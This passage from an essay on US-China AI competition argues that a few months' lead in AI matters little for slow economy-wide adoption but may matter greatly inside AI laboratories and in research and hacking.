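Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the speed of change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between better AI methods, products built on them, and changes in how people work. The last step is slow because organisations have to redesign their procedures and test new systems where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because replacing the steam engine helped little until owners rearranged the whole building.

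If adoption takes 20 years, a three-month lead is about 1 per cent of that time and an eight-month lead about 3 per cent. A country could easily lose more time than that through slow procurement or a shortage of trained staff.

Chinese official plans emphasise adoption. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In July 2026, while US officials were worrying about Kimi K3, Chow's newspaper reported that President Xi Jinping had called for "openness" in AI development. Open-weight models suit that aim because companies in other countries can adopt them without permission from a US supplier.

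Not all founders of Chinese laboratories share the emphasis on use. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. He said that people often spoke of a one- or two-year gap between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

AI laboratories provide the strongest evidence against applying the diffusion view to the lead. They use AI as well as develop it, and they have adopted it very quickly. At Anthropic, the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Laboratories face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital or a factory, because their staff already understand the technology and mostly work on computers. Even if Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the wider economy will take decades to change,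 a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal in AI research and hacking, where people can use a new model the day it is ready.
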